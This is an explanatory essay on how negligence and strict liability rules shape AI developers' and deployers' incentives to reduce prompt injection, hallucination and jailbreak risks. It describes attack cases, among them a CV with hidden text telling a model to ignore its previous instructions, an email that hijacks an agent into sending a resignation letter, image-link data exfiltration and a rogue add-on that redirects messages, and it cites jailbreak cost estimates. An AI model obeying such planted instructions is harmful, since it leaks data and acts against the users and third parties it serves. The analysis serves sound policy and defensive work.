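# Liability for unfixable AI vulnerabilities and developers' incentives to invest in safety

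## What is an unfixable AI vulnerability, and who can still reduce the risk?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies now connect these models to email accounts, browsers, payment systems and customer records, and let them carry out tasks there with little supervision. A model used this way is called an agent. When an agent forwards a confidential file to a stranger, or a chatbot invents a fact that someone relies on, somebody loses money. Who bears the loss depends on a contract, a court or luck.

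Most software flaws can be patched, but language models have some weaknesses that nobody knows how to remove. Engineers can only make these "unfixable vulnerabilities" rarer or less damaging, so some loss will occur every year whatever anyone does. How the parties divide that loss affects safety as well as fairness, because a firm has more reason to spend money on preventing failures when it pays for them than when it can pass the cost to its customers or to strangers. The economics of accident law studies this link between who pays and who takes precautions.

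Four parties are involved. The developer trains the underlying model and sells or releases it. The deployer builds the model into a product or runs it in its own business. The user gives the system tasks or relies on its output. A third party has no contract with the developer or the deployer but is harmed, like an employee whose records leak from a company's mailbox. One firm can hold two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and sells a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, that runs on them.

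### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model will process. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. The recruiter's prompt asks whether a CV meets the requirements, and the CV follows as data. An applicant adds hidden text to the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the applicant's data as a command.

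The title refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which specify in advance which part of a request is command and which is data, so the database never runs the data. They can't apply the same fix inside a language model, because the model doesn't separate commands from data. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text and predicts the next fragment from all of it. Developers can train a model to favour instructions from the right source, label the data, or scan for suspicious phrases. David C argues that these methods impose a boundary that the technology itself lacks, and that security teams should treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will eliminate.

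The NCSC hedges this. Its wording is that there is a "good chance" of never getting a proper fix, which is an engineer's judgement and not a theorem. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a version of it. A model turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers, and the same fragment gets the same numbers whether it comes from the deployer's instructions or from a stranger's email. Suppose someone tries to tell from the model's internal numbers alone where a piece of text came from, with trusted and untrusted text equally likely. The lowest error rate anyone can reach is

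½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the numbers for trusted text differ from the numbers for untrusted text. It equals 1 if they never overlap, and any overlap leaves an error rate above zero. Untrusted text also flows into the same computation that determines whether the model refuses a request or calls a tool. And training covers finitely many examples, while an attacker can encode one request in endlessly many ways. It follows that no defence working purely inside such a model can guarantee that disguising a request won't change what the model does.

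The proof shows only that the failure rate is above zero, so the rate could in principle be tiny. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap in the model's inner layers instead of deriving it. They also exclude designs that enforce the separation elsewhere, for instance by having an ordinary program outside the model decide whether a payment goes out. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a similar limit for wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. A wrapper cannot make every output safe if it gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. The theorem does not cover systems that reject some prompts altogether, but such systems may also reject legitimate work.

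So "unfixable" means unfixable with known methods and present designs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several lines of research that might produce a firmer boundary, including data blocks that a model can read but not follow as instructions. For now, it treats role labels and delimiters as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary.

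Developers concede much the same about their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it unlikely ever to be fully solved. In an example from the company's own testing, a user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, but an attacker's email in the inbox leads it to send the chief executive a resignation letter instead. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection and that a 1% success rate for attackers is still a meaningful risk. Gavish (2026) of Google wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

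Some later results look better than those concessions suggest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios when the company's protective software was on, though 3.7% succeeded with it off. This is real progress, but 129 failures are statistically compatible with a true success rate of around 2%, even if the scenarios fairly represent what attackers do. Attackers also repeat whatever works, so their attempts won't be a fair sample.

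### Hallucinations and jailbreaks

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence, and it can occur without an attacker. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns, so spelling mistakes fade with more training. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears in the training text once or never, the model can only produce a plausible date. The researchers show, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model at the end of this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

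Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most of the industry's tests give no credit for that answer, so guessing raises the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it would rank below o4-mini on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

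OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can always abstain. That is strictly correct, so hallucination is unfixable in a weaker sense than prompt injection. A remedy exists, but it makes the model less useful. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models by having each model generate two answers to each question and abstain if they were inconsistent. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

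How often a model should abstain depends on how harmful its errors are. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right answer earns, the threshold is 75%. If a wrong answer loses no points, the best policy is to guess every time. The formula was meant for designing tests, but it applies equally well to a business. Reputation and lost sales aside, a developer whose customers bear the losses from wrong answers has an L close to zero, however large L may be for the customers.

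A jailbreak is a technique for getting past the safeguards a developer uses to stop a model from producing dangerous output, such as help with making a weapon. Here the attacker is the user, and the victims are mostly third parties. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's staff needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

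Some companies' models are much harder to break than others. In the summer of 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, which broke in every domain tested, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI warns that an expert would do better. For every weakness FAR.AI found, at least one competitor was already using a known defence.

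### "Cannot be removed" and "cannot be reduced"

Failure rates differ more than a hundredfold between models from the same year, which is hard to explain if these failures are just a fact of nature. Nobody can guarantee a rate of zero, but careful products fail far less often than careless ones, and the difference depends largely on money and engineering. People who say the problem "can't be solved" sometimes let listeners conclude that there is nothing more to do, and two critics have objected to that from opposite directions.

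Joseph Thacker, who earns bounties by finding and reporting security flaws, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the application allows the model to do after an injection succeeds. For example, an attacker might email someone whose AI assistant summarises messages and can display images. The email tells the assistant to include an image whose web address contains the summary. When the victim's browser fetches the image, the summary is recorded in the attacker's logs. The application's builder can prevent this by refusing to load images from unknown sites, even though the injection itself may still work. The other 5% of cases are harder. If a model reads security logs and raises alerts, an intruder who can write to the logs can suppress the alert. The only sure remedy is to have a person review everything, which defeats the purpose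 of the product.

The 95% figure is one practitioner's estimate. Several of the fixes also rely on the user approving each risky step, and approval can fail. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a rogue add-on rewrote its own description to redirect messages through a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved, and the approval step didn't catch it. These limits don't undermine Thacker's main point that much of the damage people blame on an unfixable model comes from a permission somebody chose to grant.

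The other critic, The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, blames the developer and calls the comparison with online scams misleading. Training helps people resist scams, which exploit human inattention, but users can do nothing about prompt injection because it exploits the model's architecture. It argues that the comparison therefore shifts responsibility from OpenAI to its users.

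Thacker has the stronger argument about what works today, because a builder can restrict permissions immediately, while nobody can redesign the language model that quickly. But The Decoder is right that only the developer can change how often the model follows a planted instruction. The builder and the developer can each take a precaution that the other can't, so each can point to what the other could have done.

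### Who controls what

Developers control how prone the model is to fail. Anthropic says it exposes its models to injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards them for refusing to comply, scans untrusted content with separate classifiers, and pays people to attack the resulting system. OpenAI trained an automated attacker that tries an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, receives a full record of the agent's reasoning, revises the attack and tries again. OpenAI then retrains the agent against the attacks that succeeded. Outsiders cannot fully copy this because OpenAI doesn't disclose those reasoning records.

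Deployers control what the model can access and who monitors it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service clerk who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to fool the clerk, so it caps the refund and flags odd requests. The NCSC passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have access only to what that stranger is allowed to access. David C also recommends logging tool calls, since the log would show an attacker's failed attempts, and an attacker will probably fail a few times before succeeding. For a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the advice is that a language model may be the wrong tool.

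The deployer's choices affect the failure rate as well as the damage. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface with safeguards on, attackers had broken through in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt. A developer therefore can't quote a single failure rate for a model, and a court or insurer deciding who was at fault for a breach will have to look at both the developer's and the deployer's decisions.

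Users can do less to reduce the risk. OpenAI asks them to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, to read confirmation requests carefully and to give narrow instructions rather than let the agent handle their inbox however it sees fit. Anthropic tells people who install its Chrome extension that inherent risks remain despite its classifiers. Users can check whether a cited case exists or a payment has the right payee, but they can't see instructions written in white text on a white background. An agent is also of little use if the user has to approve everything it does.

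Official guidance has begun to assign these jobs. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a specification from a European standards body, covers developers, "system operators" (roughly the deployers), data custodians, end-users and affected entities, as CADE's *New ETSI standard sets global baseline for securing AI systems* explains. A UK code of practice from the same year divides the roles similarly. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), developers and operators share the duty to test a system before release. Operators must also tell end-users about its limits and failure modes, using information that developers must supply. The roles can overlap. For example, AI News notes that a bank or insurer that adapts an open model to detect fraud is both developer and operator.

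Developers, deployers and users all influence how much these systems are used. Developers set prices and choose which features to release, deployers decide how many jobs to automate, and users decide how many tasks to hand over. Ten times as many tasks with the same precautions means roughly ten times the losses.

One party can control a risk while another is responsible for it. Mick McNeil, the chief of the vendor Deliverance AI, said in December 2026 that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection. Constantin (2026) reported the rest of the company's position in the headline, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*.

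### The vocabulary of accident law

Economists who study accidents distinguish two ways of reducing harm: taking more care and lowering the activity level. Care is spending or effort that lowers the chance or size of a loss, such as more adversarial training, a refund cap, or a second look at a confirmation box. The activity level is how much of the risky thing anyone does. A deployer takes more care when it adds a filter to its email agent, and lowers its activity level when it lets the agent handle half as many emails.

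Negligence and strict liability, the two basic liability rules, differ in how they treat a careful firm. Under negligence, a firm pays for the harm it causes only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. If the firm could eliminate a flaw, the choice of rule might not matter much, since a careful firm would cause no harm and owe nothing under either. The choice matters when a vulnerability is unfixable, because the firm's agent will still occasionally wire money to a thief even if the firm takes all reasonable care. The victim bears that loss under negligence, whereas the firm bears it under strict liability.

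Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. A user who knows that the bank will refund any mistaken payment has less reason to read the confirmation box. Similarly, a developer has less reason to take care if its contracts leave the losses with its customers.

Economists use "residual risk" more narrowly than the NCSC's advice does, to mean the expected harm left once everyone has taken every precaution worth its cost. Reducing this risk further would cost more than it saved, so its presence doesn't mean that anyone has failed.

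### A running example

Suppose ten deployers use the same developer's model. Each runs 1 million agent tasks a year, and 1,000 of those tasks expose the agent to a planted instruction. The attack succeeds 5% of the time, so each deployer has 50 successful attacks a year. If each successful attack costs $20,000, each deployer's system causes $1 million in losses a year, for a total of $10 million across all ten.

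Two precautions are available. The developer can spend $2 million a year on research that cuts the success rate from 5% to 2% for all ten deployers. Each deployer can spend $100,000 a year on controls, such as tighter permissions and better monitoring, that halve the harm from each success.

| Precautions | Successes per deployer | Harm per success | Losses, all ten | Cost of precautions | Total yearly cost |
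|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | $20,000 | $10m | $0 | $10m |
| Research only | 20 | $20,000 | $4m | $2m | $6m |
| Controls only | 50 | $10,000 | $5m | $1m | $6m |
| Both | 20 | $10,000 | $2m | $3m | $5m |

Each precaution makes the other less valuable. Research prevents $6 million of losses if nobody has controls, but only $3 million if everybody does, because controls would have halved the damage from each attack it stops. That is still more than the $2 million it costs. Controls cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of losses without the research, or $2 million with it. So both are worth having, and the $2 million of losses in the bottom row is the residual risk. Who bears the losses doesn't change these totals, but it does affect whether anybody buys the precautions.

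The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but they aren't far-fetched. The success rates of 5% and 2% fall between the 8% that Anthropic measured in browser tests of Opus 4.5 alone and the 1.4% it measured with its newest safeguards. The share of tasks that encounter an attack, 0.1%, may be low. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point found signs of injection in nearly 1% of the prompts it observed in the spring of 2026. Prompts and tasks are different units, but if 1% of tasks encountered a planted instruction, the losses with no precautions would be $100 million instead of $10 million, and the case for both precautions would be far stronger. The $20,000 figure isn't based on a comparable measurement.

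The best activity level depends on the expected loss per task, which averages $1 with neither precaution and 20 cents with both. A task worth 50 cents to the deployer is therefore worth running when both precautions are in place but not when neither is, though a deployer that doesn't bear the loss will run it either way.

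## Which liability rule rewards reducing a risk that cannot be removed?

Both precautions in the running example are worth their cost, but nobody has a reason to buy them while the losses fall on strangers. A liability rule creates that reason by making somebody pay for the losses. Economists have compared such rules using simple algebra since the 1970s. The two basic rules encourage ordinary care equally, but they have different effects on how heavily people use a risky technology and whether anyone invents a safer version.

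### The accident model

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard version. An injurer spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the last. An accident costs its victim L. The expected cost to everyone together is

x + p(x)L,

which is the spending on care plus the losses that care fails to prevent. The best level of care, x*, makes that sum as small as possible. Beyond x*, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of loss, so x* usually leaves some accidents, and p(x*)L is the residual risk.

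Take one deployer from the running example, at a time when the developer has done no research. Without controls, it spends nothing and its agent causes $1 million of losses a year. With controls, it spends $100,000 and its agent causes $500,000 of losses, for a total of $600,000. So x* includes the controls. (They shrink the loss from each attack and not the number of attacks, but Shavell notes that the results hold either way.)

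Under strict liability, the deployer pays for both its care and all the losses. Its total is x + p(x)L, which is also the total cost to society, so it compares $600,000 with $1 million and buys the controls. Under negligence, suppose the court sets the required level of care at x*. A deployer without controls is negligent and pays the full $1 million. A deployer with controls pays only $100,000, and the victims bear the other $500,000 in losses. The deployer therefore buys the controls under this rule too, but nothing beyond x*, because x* already frees it from liability. Both rules produce the best level of care, a result Shavell credits to a 1973 paper by the economist John Brown.

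Courts applying negligence need a way to find x*. The best-known is the Hand formula, which the American judge Learned Hand stated in a 1947 case. Under this formula, a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than P × L, the probability of the accident times the loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses the formula in relation to AI developers' duties and notes that scholars dispute it as a definition of negligence. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists compare B with the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. For one deployer's controls, B is $100,000 and the prevented loss is $500,000, so skipping them is careless.

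The developer's research passes the same test, since it costs $2 million and prevents at least $3 million of losses. A court that knew those figures would find a developer negligent for not doing the research, but no court will know them, because nobody knows what a line of research will find until it is done. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how large the harm was and who caused it, while under negligence it must also determine what the injurer should have done and what it did.

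### Why careful firms can still run too many tasks

People who take equal care can still cause different numbers of accidents. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, imagines drivers who all take proper care but occasionally hit a pedestrian. Under negligence, these drivers owe nothing, so they consider only what a trip is worth to them when deciding how far to drive. Under strict liability, each extra mile adds to the damages a driver can expect to pay, so some trips are no longer worthwhile.

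Liability rules affect how much a seller sells by changing the price. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers don't pay for the injuries they cause, so competition pushes fares down to the cost of running the taxi. Passengers then take too many rides, and the taxis hit too many pedestrians. Under strict liability, the fare includes the expected cost of the injuries, so passengers take fewer rides.

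In symbols, let z be the number of times someone does the risky thing and b(z) the benefit they get from it. Society wants to maximise

b(z) − z(x + p(x)L).

An injurer under strict liability stops when one more use is worth less than the cost of care plus the expected harm, x* + p(x*)L, while a careful injurer under negligence continues until one more use is worth less than the cost of care alone, x*. The difference, p(x*)L, is the residual risk of a single use, and it remains above zero when a vulnerability cannot be fixed. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, warn that accidents in which every party behaved properly may become more common with AI. Under negligence, injurers don't take the harm from those accidents into account.

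In the running example, the precautions cost the same however many tasks the agents run, so only the residual loss, 20 cents a task with both precautions in place, affects whether another task is worth running. Under negligence, a deployer will run a task worth 5 cents to it because somebody else bears the 20-cent loss. Under strict developer liability, the developer has to recover the 20 cents from its customers, and at the higher price the deployer won't run the task.

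This works only if the price rises with use. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares flat subscriptions with fees per token, the fragment of text by which developers meter their models. A fee per token reduces use by making each use more expensive, while a subscription does not affect the decision to run another task. *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) suggests that manufacturers record how much each customer uses a machine and charge a fee equal to the expected liability. Even a metered fee is crude if it is the same for every task. In the example, only one task in a thousand meets a planted instruction, and a deployer whose agent reads only its own files would pay 20 cents per task for a risk it hardly creates.

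Lawyers disagree about whether negligence law ignores the question of whether an activity was worth its risk. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that after a car accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the developer ran the usual tests but not whether it should have released the model.

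Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that releasing a dangerous model can just as naturally be called a lack of care. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Social norms excuse a driver who takes the scenic route, but Ramakrishnan doubts a jury would excuse a developer who released a model knowing that nobody could predict or prevent its harmful behaviour.

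Ramakrishnan is persuasive about release, which is a yes-or-no decision. But in the running example, the model is worth releasing because many of its tasks are worth far more than 20 cents, and no jury would call the release careless. The tasks worth less than 20 cents are wasteful, and a court judging the release would not identify them.

Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake. The algebra doesn't support that requirement either, because the gap between the rules is p(x*)L per use and the total grows as more people take part.

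### Research into methods that don't exist yet

A court can check filters and permissions, but research is harder to check. Shavell's 2005 survey explains why research therefore behaves like the activity level. If a court can't observe some part of an injurer's behaviour, or can't determine the right amount of it, the court can't include it in the standard of care. Negligence then gives the injurer no legal reason to get that part right. Strict liability does give it a reason, because the injurer pays for the consequences whether or not a court can trace them to a decision.

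Guerra and colleagues apply this to robots, in a model that fits AI agents well. They treat research as a durable precaution, which the maker pays for once and which protects every later use. In a simplified version of their model, spending r million dollars on research leaves expected losses of A/r million dollars, where A grows in proportion to use. Suppose $1 million of research would leave $4 million of losses. Then $2 million would leave $2 million, and $4 million would leave $1 million. Research and losses together come to $5 million, $4 million and $5 million, so $2 million is the best budget. In general, the best r is the square root of A, so if use quadruples, the research budget should double.

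A manufacturer that pays for the losses will invest this amount in safety without a court order. Under negligence, a court would have to require the investment, and Guerra and colleagues doubt that any court could. Judges have no direct information about how far a technology should have advanced by a given date, so it is difficult to hold a firm negligent for failing to invent something.

Suppose the court in the running example applies negligence and judges everyone by current practice. Controls already exist, so each deployer buys them to avoid liability. The developer uses the same training methods as its competitors, so the court finds it careful and it pays nothing for the $5 million of losses that remain. Spending $2 million on the research would save the victims $3 million but save the developer nothing, so the developer does no research.

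Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, argue that judging care by custom disadvantages innovators and favours firms that copy conventional technology. A firm that follows custom can defend itself by showing that other firms do the same, while a firm that tries something new has to persuade a court that departing from custom was reasonable.

But courts do not have to defer to custom. A 1932 decision, also by Learned Hand, held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up the weather forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt available equipment. By the same reasoning, once an AI safety tool is available, a developer couldn't defend not using it by pointing out that its competitors don't use it either.

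A court following the tugboat case could now push weaker developers towards the best, because FAR.AI found that for every weakness in its tests, at least one competitor was already using a known defence. The tug owners only had to buy a radio that was already on sale in the 1920s, so following that case would do much less to push the best developer further.

A rising standard can even leave the inventor worse off. Suppose the developer in the example finds the method that cuts the attack success rate from 5% to 2%, and courts then require it. The developer already met the old standard and owed nothing, so the discovery saves it no liability and leaves it $2 million a year poorer. It gains only if it can charge rivals for the method or win customers while they catch up.

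Economists have tried to repair the negligence rule. *Innovative Negligence Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2013) recommends that courts set standards based mainly on the safety a firm achieves, not on how much it spends. If the standard allows attackers a 5% success rate, a developer that finds a cheaper way to reach 5% keeps the saving. If the standard instead required a set amount of spending on adversarial training, the developer would have to keep spending that amount. The published version of the article also shows how courts can improve firms' decisions about adopting a new technology by setting the standard above or below ordinary due care, depending on whether the technology lowers or raises expected harm. Both changes help, but a developer that has reached 5% still gains nothing from reaching 2%. For technology that the injurer can use to reduce harm, the 2013 version recommends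 strict liability.

Another possible fix is to judge designs in hindsight. Ben-Shahar observes in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* that courts often judge a design using knowledge that wasn't available when the manufacturer made the product, as they did with asbestos, although the law on this is unsettled. A developer that expected this would have some reason to find a better method before the trial. But if nobody found one, the court would have nothing to compare the old design with, and the developer would escape liability.

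Strict liability avoids these problems because nobody has to decide what the developer should have invented. The developer avoids paying for every accident it prevents, whether it used a known technique or one that no judge has heard of. Formal work on self-driving cars points the same way. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models a manufacturer that can invest in safety and drivers who can choose between an ordinary car and an autonomous one. It finds that holding both the manufacturer and the drivers strictly liable leads to more efficient research than negligence does.

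This result doesn't hold in every case. *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* studies innovations that change both the cost of prevention and the chance of an accident, and finds that which rule encourages more innovation depends on the type of innovation and on how the regulator behaves. A regulator that could commit in advance to a demanding standard might encourage research under negligence, but it would have to know roughly what research could achieve.

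### Strict liability with a defence against careless deployers

Making the developer strictly liable for all losses would be the simplest way to encourage research, but it would remove the deployers' incentive to take care. In the running example, the developer faces $10 million of losses, or $4 million if it does the research, so it spends $2 million to avoid $6 million of losses. The deployers drop their controls, because each would have to spend $100,000 to prevent losses that it no longer bears, assuming that the developer doesn't pay it to take care.

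*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss encourages that party to underinvest in reducing it. Shavell's survey shows the same for accidents that an injurer and a victim can both take care to prevent, where the victim takes no care if the injurer always pays.

The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the injurer pays unless the victim was careless. Guerra and colleagues extend it to three parties. Under their rule, a careless operator pays for the accident, a careless victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays if both took proper care, even if the machine had no defect. An operator is careless if, for example, it ignores the machine's alerts or uses the machine for a job it wasn't intended for. With an AI agent, the equivalent would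 be giving it access to the company's whole mailbox when it needed only one folder.

Under this rule, each deployer in the example compares the $100,000 cost of controls with the full losses from its own system, which are $400,000 even if the developer has done the research, so it buys the controls. The developer now faces losses of $5 million without the research and $2 million with it. The research costs $2 million and saves $3 million, so the developer still does it.

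If the victims are all outsiders who could not have prevented the harm, the yearly bill under each rule is as follows.

| Rule | Precautions taken | Developer pays | Deployers pay | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Neither | $0 | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Negligence at current practice | Controls | $0 | $1m | $5m | $6m |
| Strict developer liability | Research | $6m | $0 | $0 | $6m |
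| Strict developer liability with a defence | Both | $4m | $1m | $0 | $5m |

Negligence and plain strict liability each waste $1 million here, negligence because the research isn't done and strict liability because the controls aren't used. The two amounts are equal only because of the figures invented for this example. If attacks were ten times as common, missing the research would waste $28 million a year and missing the controls would waste $19 million, because the research prevents 60% of the losses and the controls prevent only half.

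The defence can weaken the incentive to make a product safer, because a developer can also save money by persuading courts that its customers were careless. If courts wrongly blame deployers with proper controls in more than a third of cases, the research saves the developer less than $2 million, and the developer stops it. The same threshold applies to victims who never sue, perhaps because they don't know which company's agent leaked their records. The research is financially worthwhile only if victims recover at least two-thirds of their losses from the developer.

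Guerra and colleagues see some benefit in developers wanting to blame others, because developers will then build recording devices into their machines to prove what the operator did. Logs of permissions and tool calls would help a court, but a developer designing them has more reason to record its customers' mistakes than its own model's.

### What strict liability might cost

The main objection to strict liability is that it deters useful products along with dangerous ones. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that litigation costs and other factors can push prices too high and discourage worthwhile purchases, while market forces often make firms improve safety anyway because harmful products lose customers. The market argument is weaker when the victims are outsiders, because a deployer may keep buying a model that leaks strangers' data. The litigation cost argument is more serious. Shavell's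 2005 survey cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. At a dollar for each dollar, compensating a victim for a residual loss of 20 cents costs 40 cents in total. A task worth 30 cents would then be abandoned, although it would be worth running if the victim bore the loss.

Strict liability produces more claims than negligence, but each is simpler because nobody has to prove carelessness. Shavell finds that theory alone doesn't show which rule is cheaper to administer.

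*Torts v Technology Accommodating Disruptive Innovation* (2016) defends the negligence rule because it spares innovators potentially ruinous liability for risks nobody could have known about. This argument is fair for an unforeseen side effect of a new drug, but it is weaker for prompt injection, which developers describe in their own publications and measure before each release.

Weil answers the innovation objection by arguing that if a product's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue. Liability slows them down only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when they should slow down. This assumes that the developer and its customers receive most of the benefits. Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability on the grounds that they often don't. For example, a developer might release an open model that helps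 a few attackers and many more defenders. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the attacks, but the defenders would not have to pay the developer for the help they received.

The scoring formula for hallucinations shows how this can distort an ordinary product. Suppose a right answer is worth $10 to a user and a wrong one costs $30, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 75%. If the developer must pay the $30 but collects only $2 of the $10 through its price, it will want the model to stay silent unless that chance exceeds 30/(30 + 2), or about 94%, and users will lose many answers worth having. An email agent sold by the task is a much easier case, because the deployer receives most of the benefit and can pay for it.

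Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully drawn strict liability rule for clear malfunctions would largely avoid this problem, but would rather let juries infer carelessness from the malfunction itself. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this would bring negligence closer to strict liability. A developer that expected to lose most such cases would have nearly as much reason to do research as one that was strictly liable.

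Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. A company that tests its product creates a record of what it knew. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs can use this record to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the victim's loss. In a separate paper on product recalls, Ben-Shahar shows that the law can weaken manufacturers' incentive to learn how risky their existing products are. Strict liability helps somewhat, because a developer that must pay whether or not it knew of a risk has less to gain from ignorance, but the threat of punitive damages remains.

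Making the developer liable does not always change much either. In Tsoy's main model, the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, and the upstream provider may invest too little in safety because its fees don't fully repay it for the benefit of that investment. Tsoy finds a similar result when the provider is liable. That makes sense where the two sides already bargain over fees, since liability then only moves a cost from one to the other. When strangers bear the losses, liability adds a cost that neither side was counting. If deployers were already paying for accidents, the effect of developer liability on safety research depends on whether deployers can recognise a safer model and reward it.

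Weil also concedes that developers will fund too little safety research even when they are fully liable. The research is partly a public good, meaning that people who didn't pay for it can still benefit. Suppose there are two developers like the one in the example, each with ten careful deployers, and a method that costs $4 million to discover and nothing to copy would save each developer $3 million. Together they would save $6 million, but neither would pay $4 million alone to save $3 million. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for such work.

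### Why the victim matters

Shavell's 1980 article concludes that no liability rule based only on the harm and on how careful each side was can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right activity level, because each side would have to bear all the losses. The better rule depends on whether it is more important to restrain injurers' activity or victims'.

For prompt injection, the activity that matters is usually the developer's and deployers'. An employee whose records leak from a company mailbox can't sensibly reduce the risk by having fewer records, so compensating that employee in full does little to weaken incentives. Hallucinations often harm the user who asked the question, and releasing the developer from liability when the user was careless would preserve the user's reason to check the answer. But a user who checks properly, and knows the developer will pay for harm from any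 remaining errors, has little reason to avoid questions that the model answers badly.

In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue for different rules for different uses of AI and different kinds of harm. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) likewise objects to applying strict liability to every AI harm. The same company's assistant might forward a stranger's medical file and give a user a wrong date. The stranger could have done nothing about the first failure, while the user could have looked up the date.

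## Who is liable for these failures under present law?

Under American law, liability depends mainly on the kind of harm. Someone physically injured by an AI product can sue the developer or the deployer, but someone who loses only money usually has to rely on a contract. The European Union will soon make software companies strictly liable for certain harms, but not for most of those a hijacked agent causes.

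### Negligence

Most American accident law comes from court decisions in the fifty states. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone, including AI developers, already owes other people a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure them or damage their property. A victim has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If no known method removes a weakness, failing to remove it isn't careless, so the victim has to identify a smaller precaution the defendant should have taken, such as adding a filter, restricting a permission or delaying a release.

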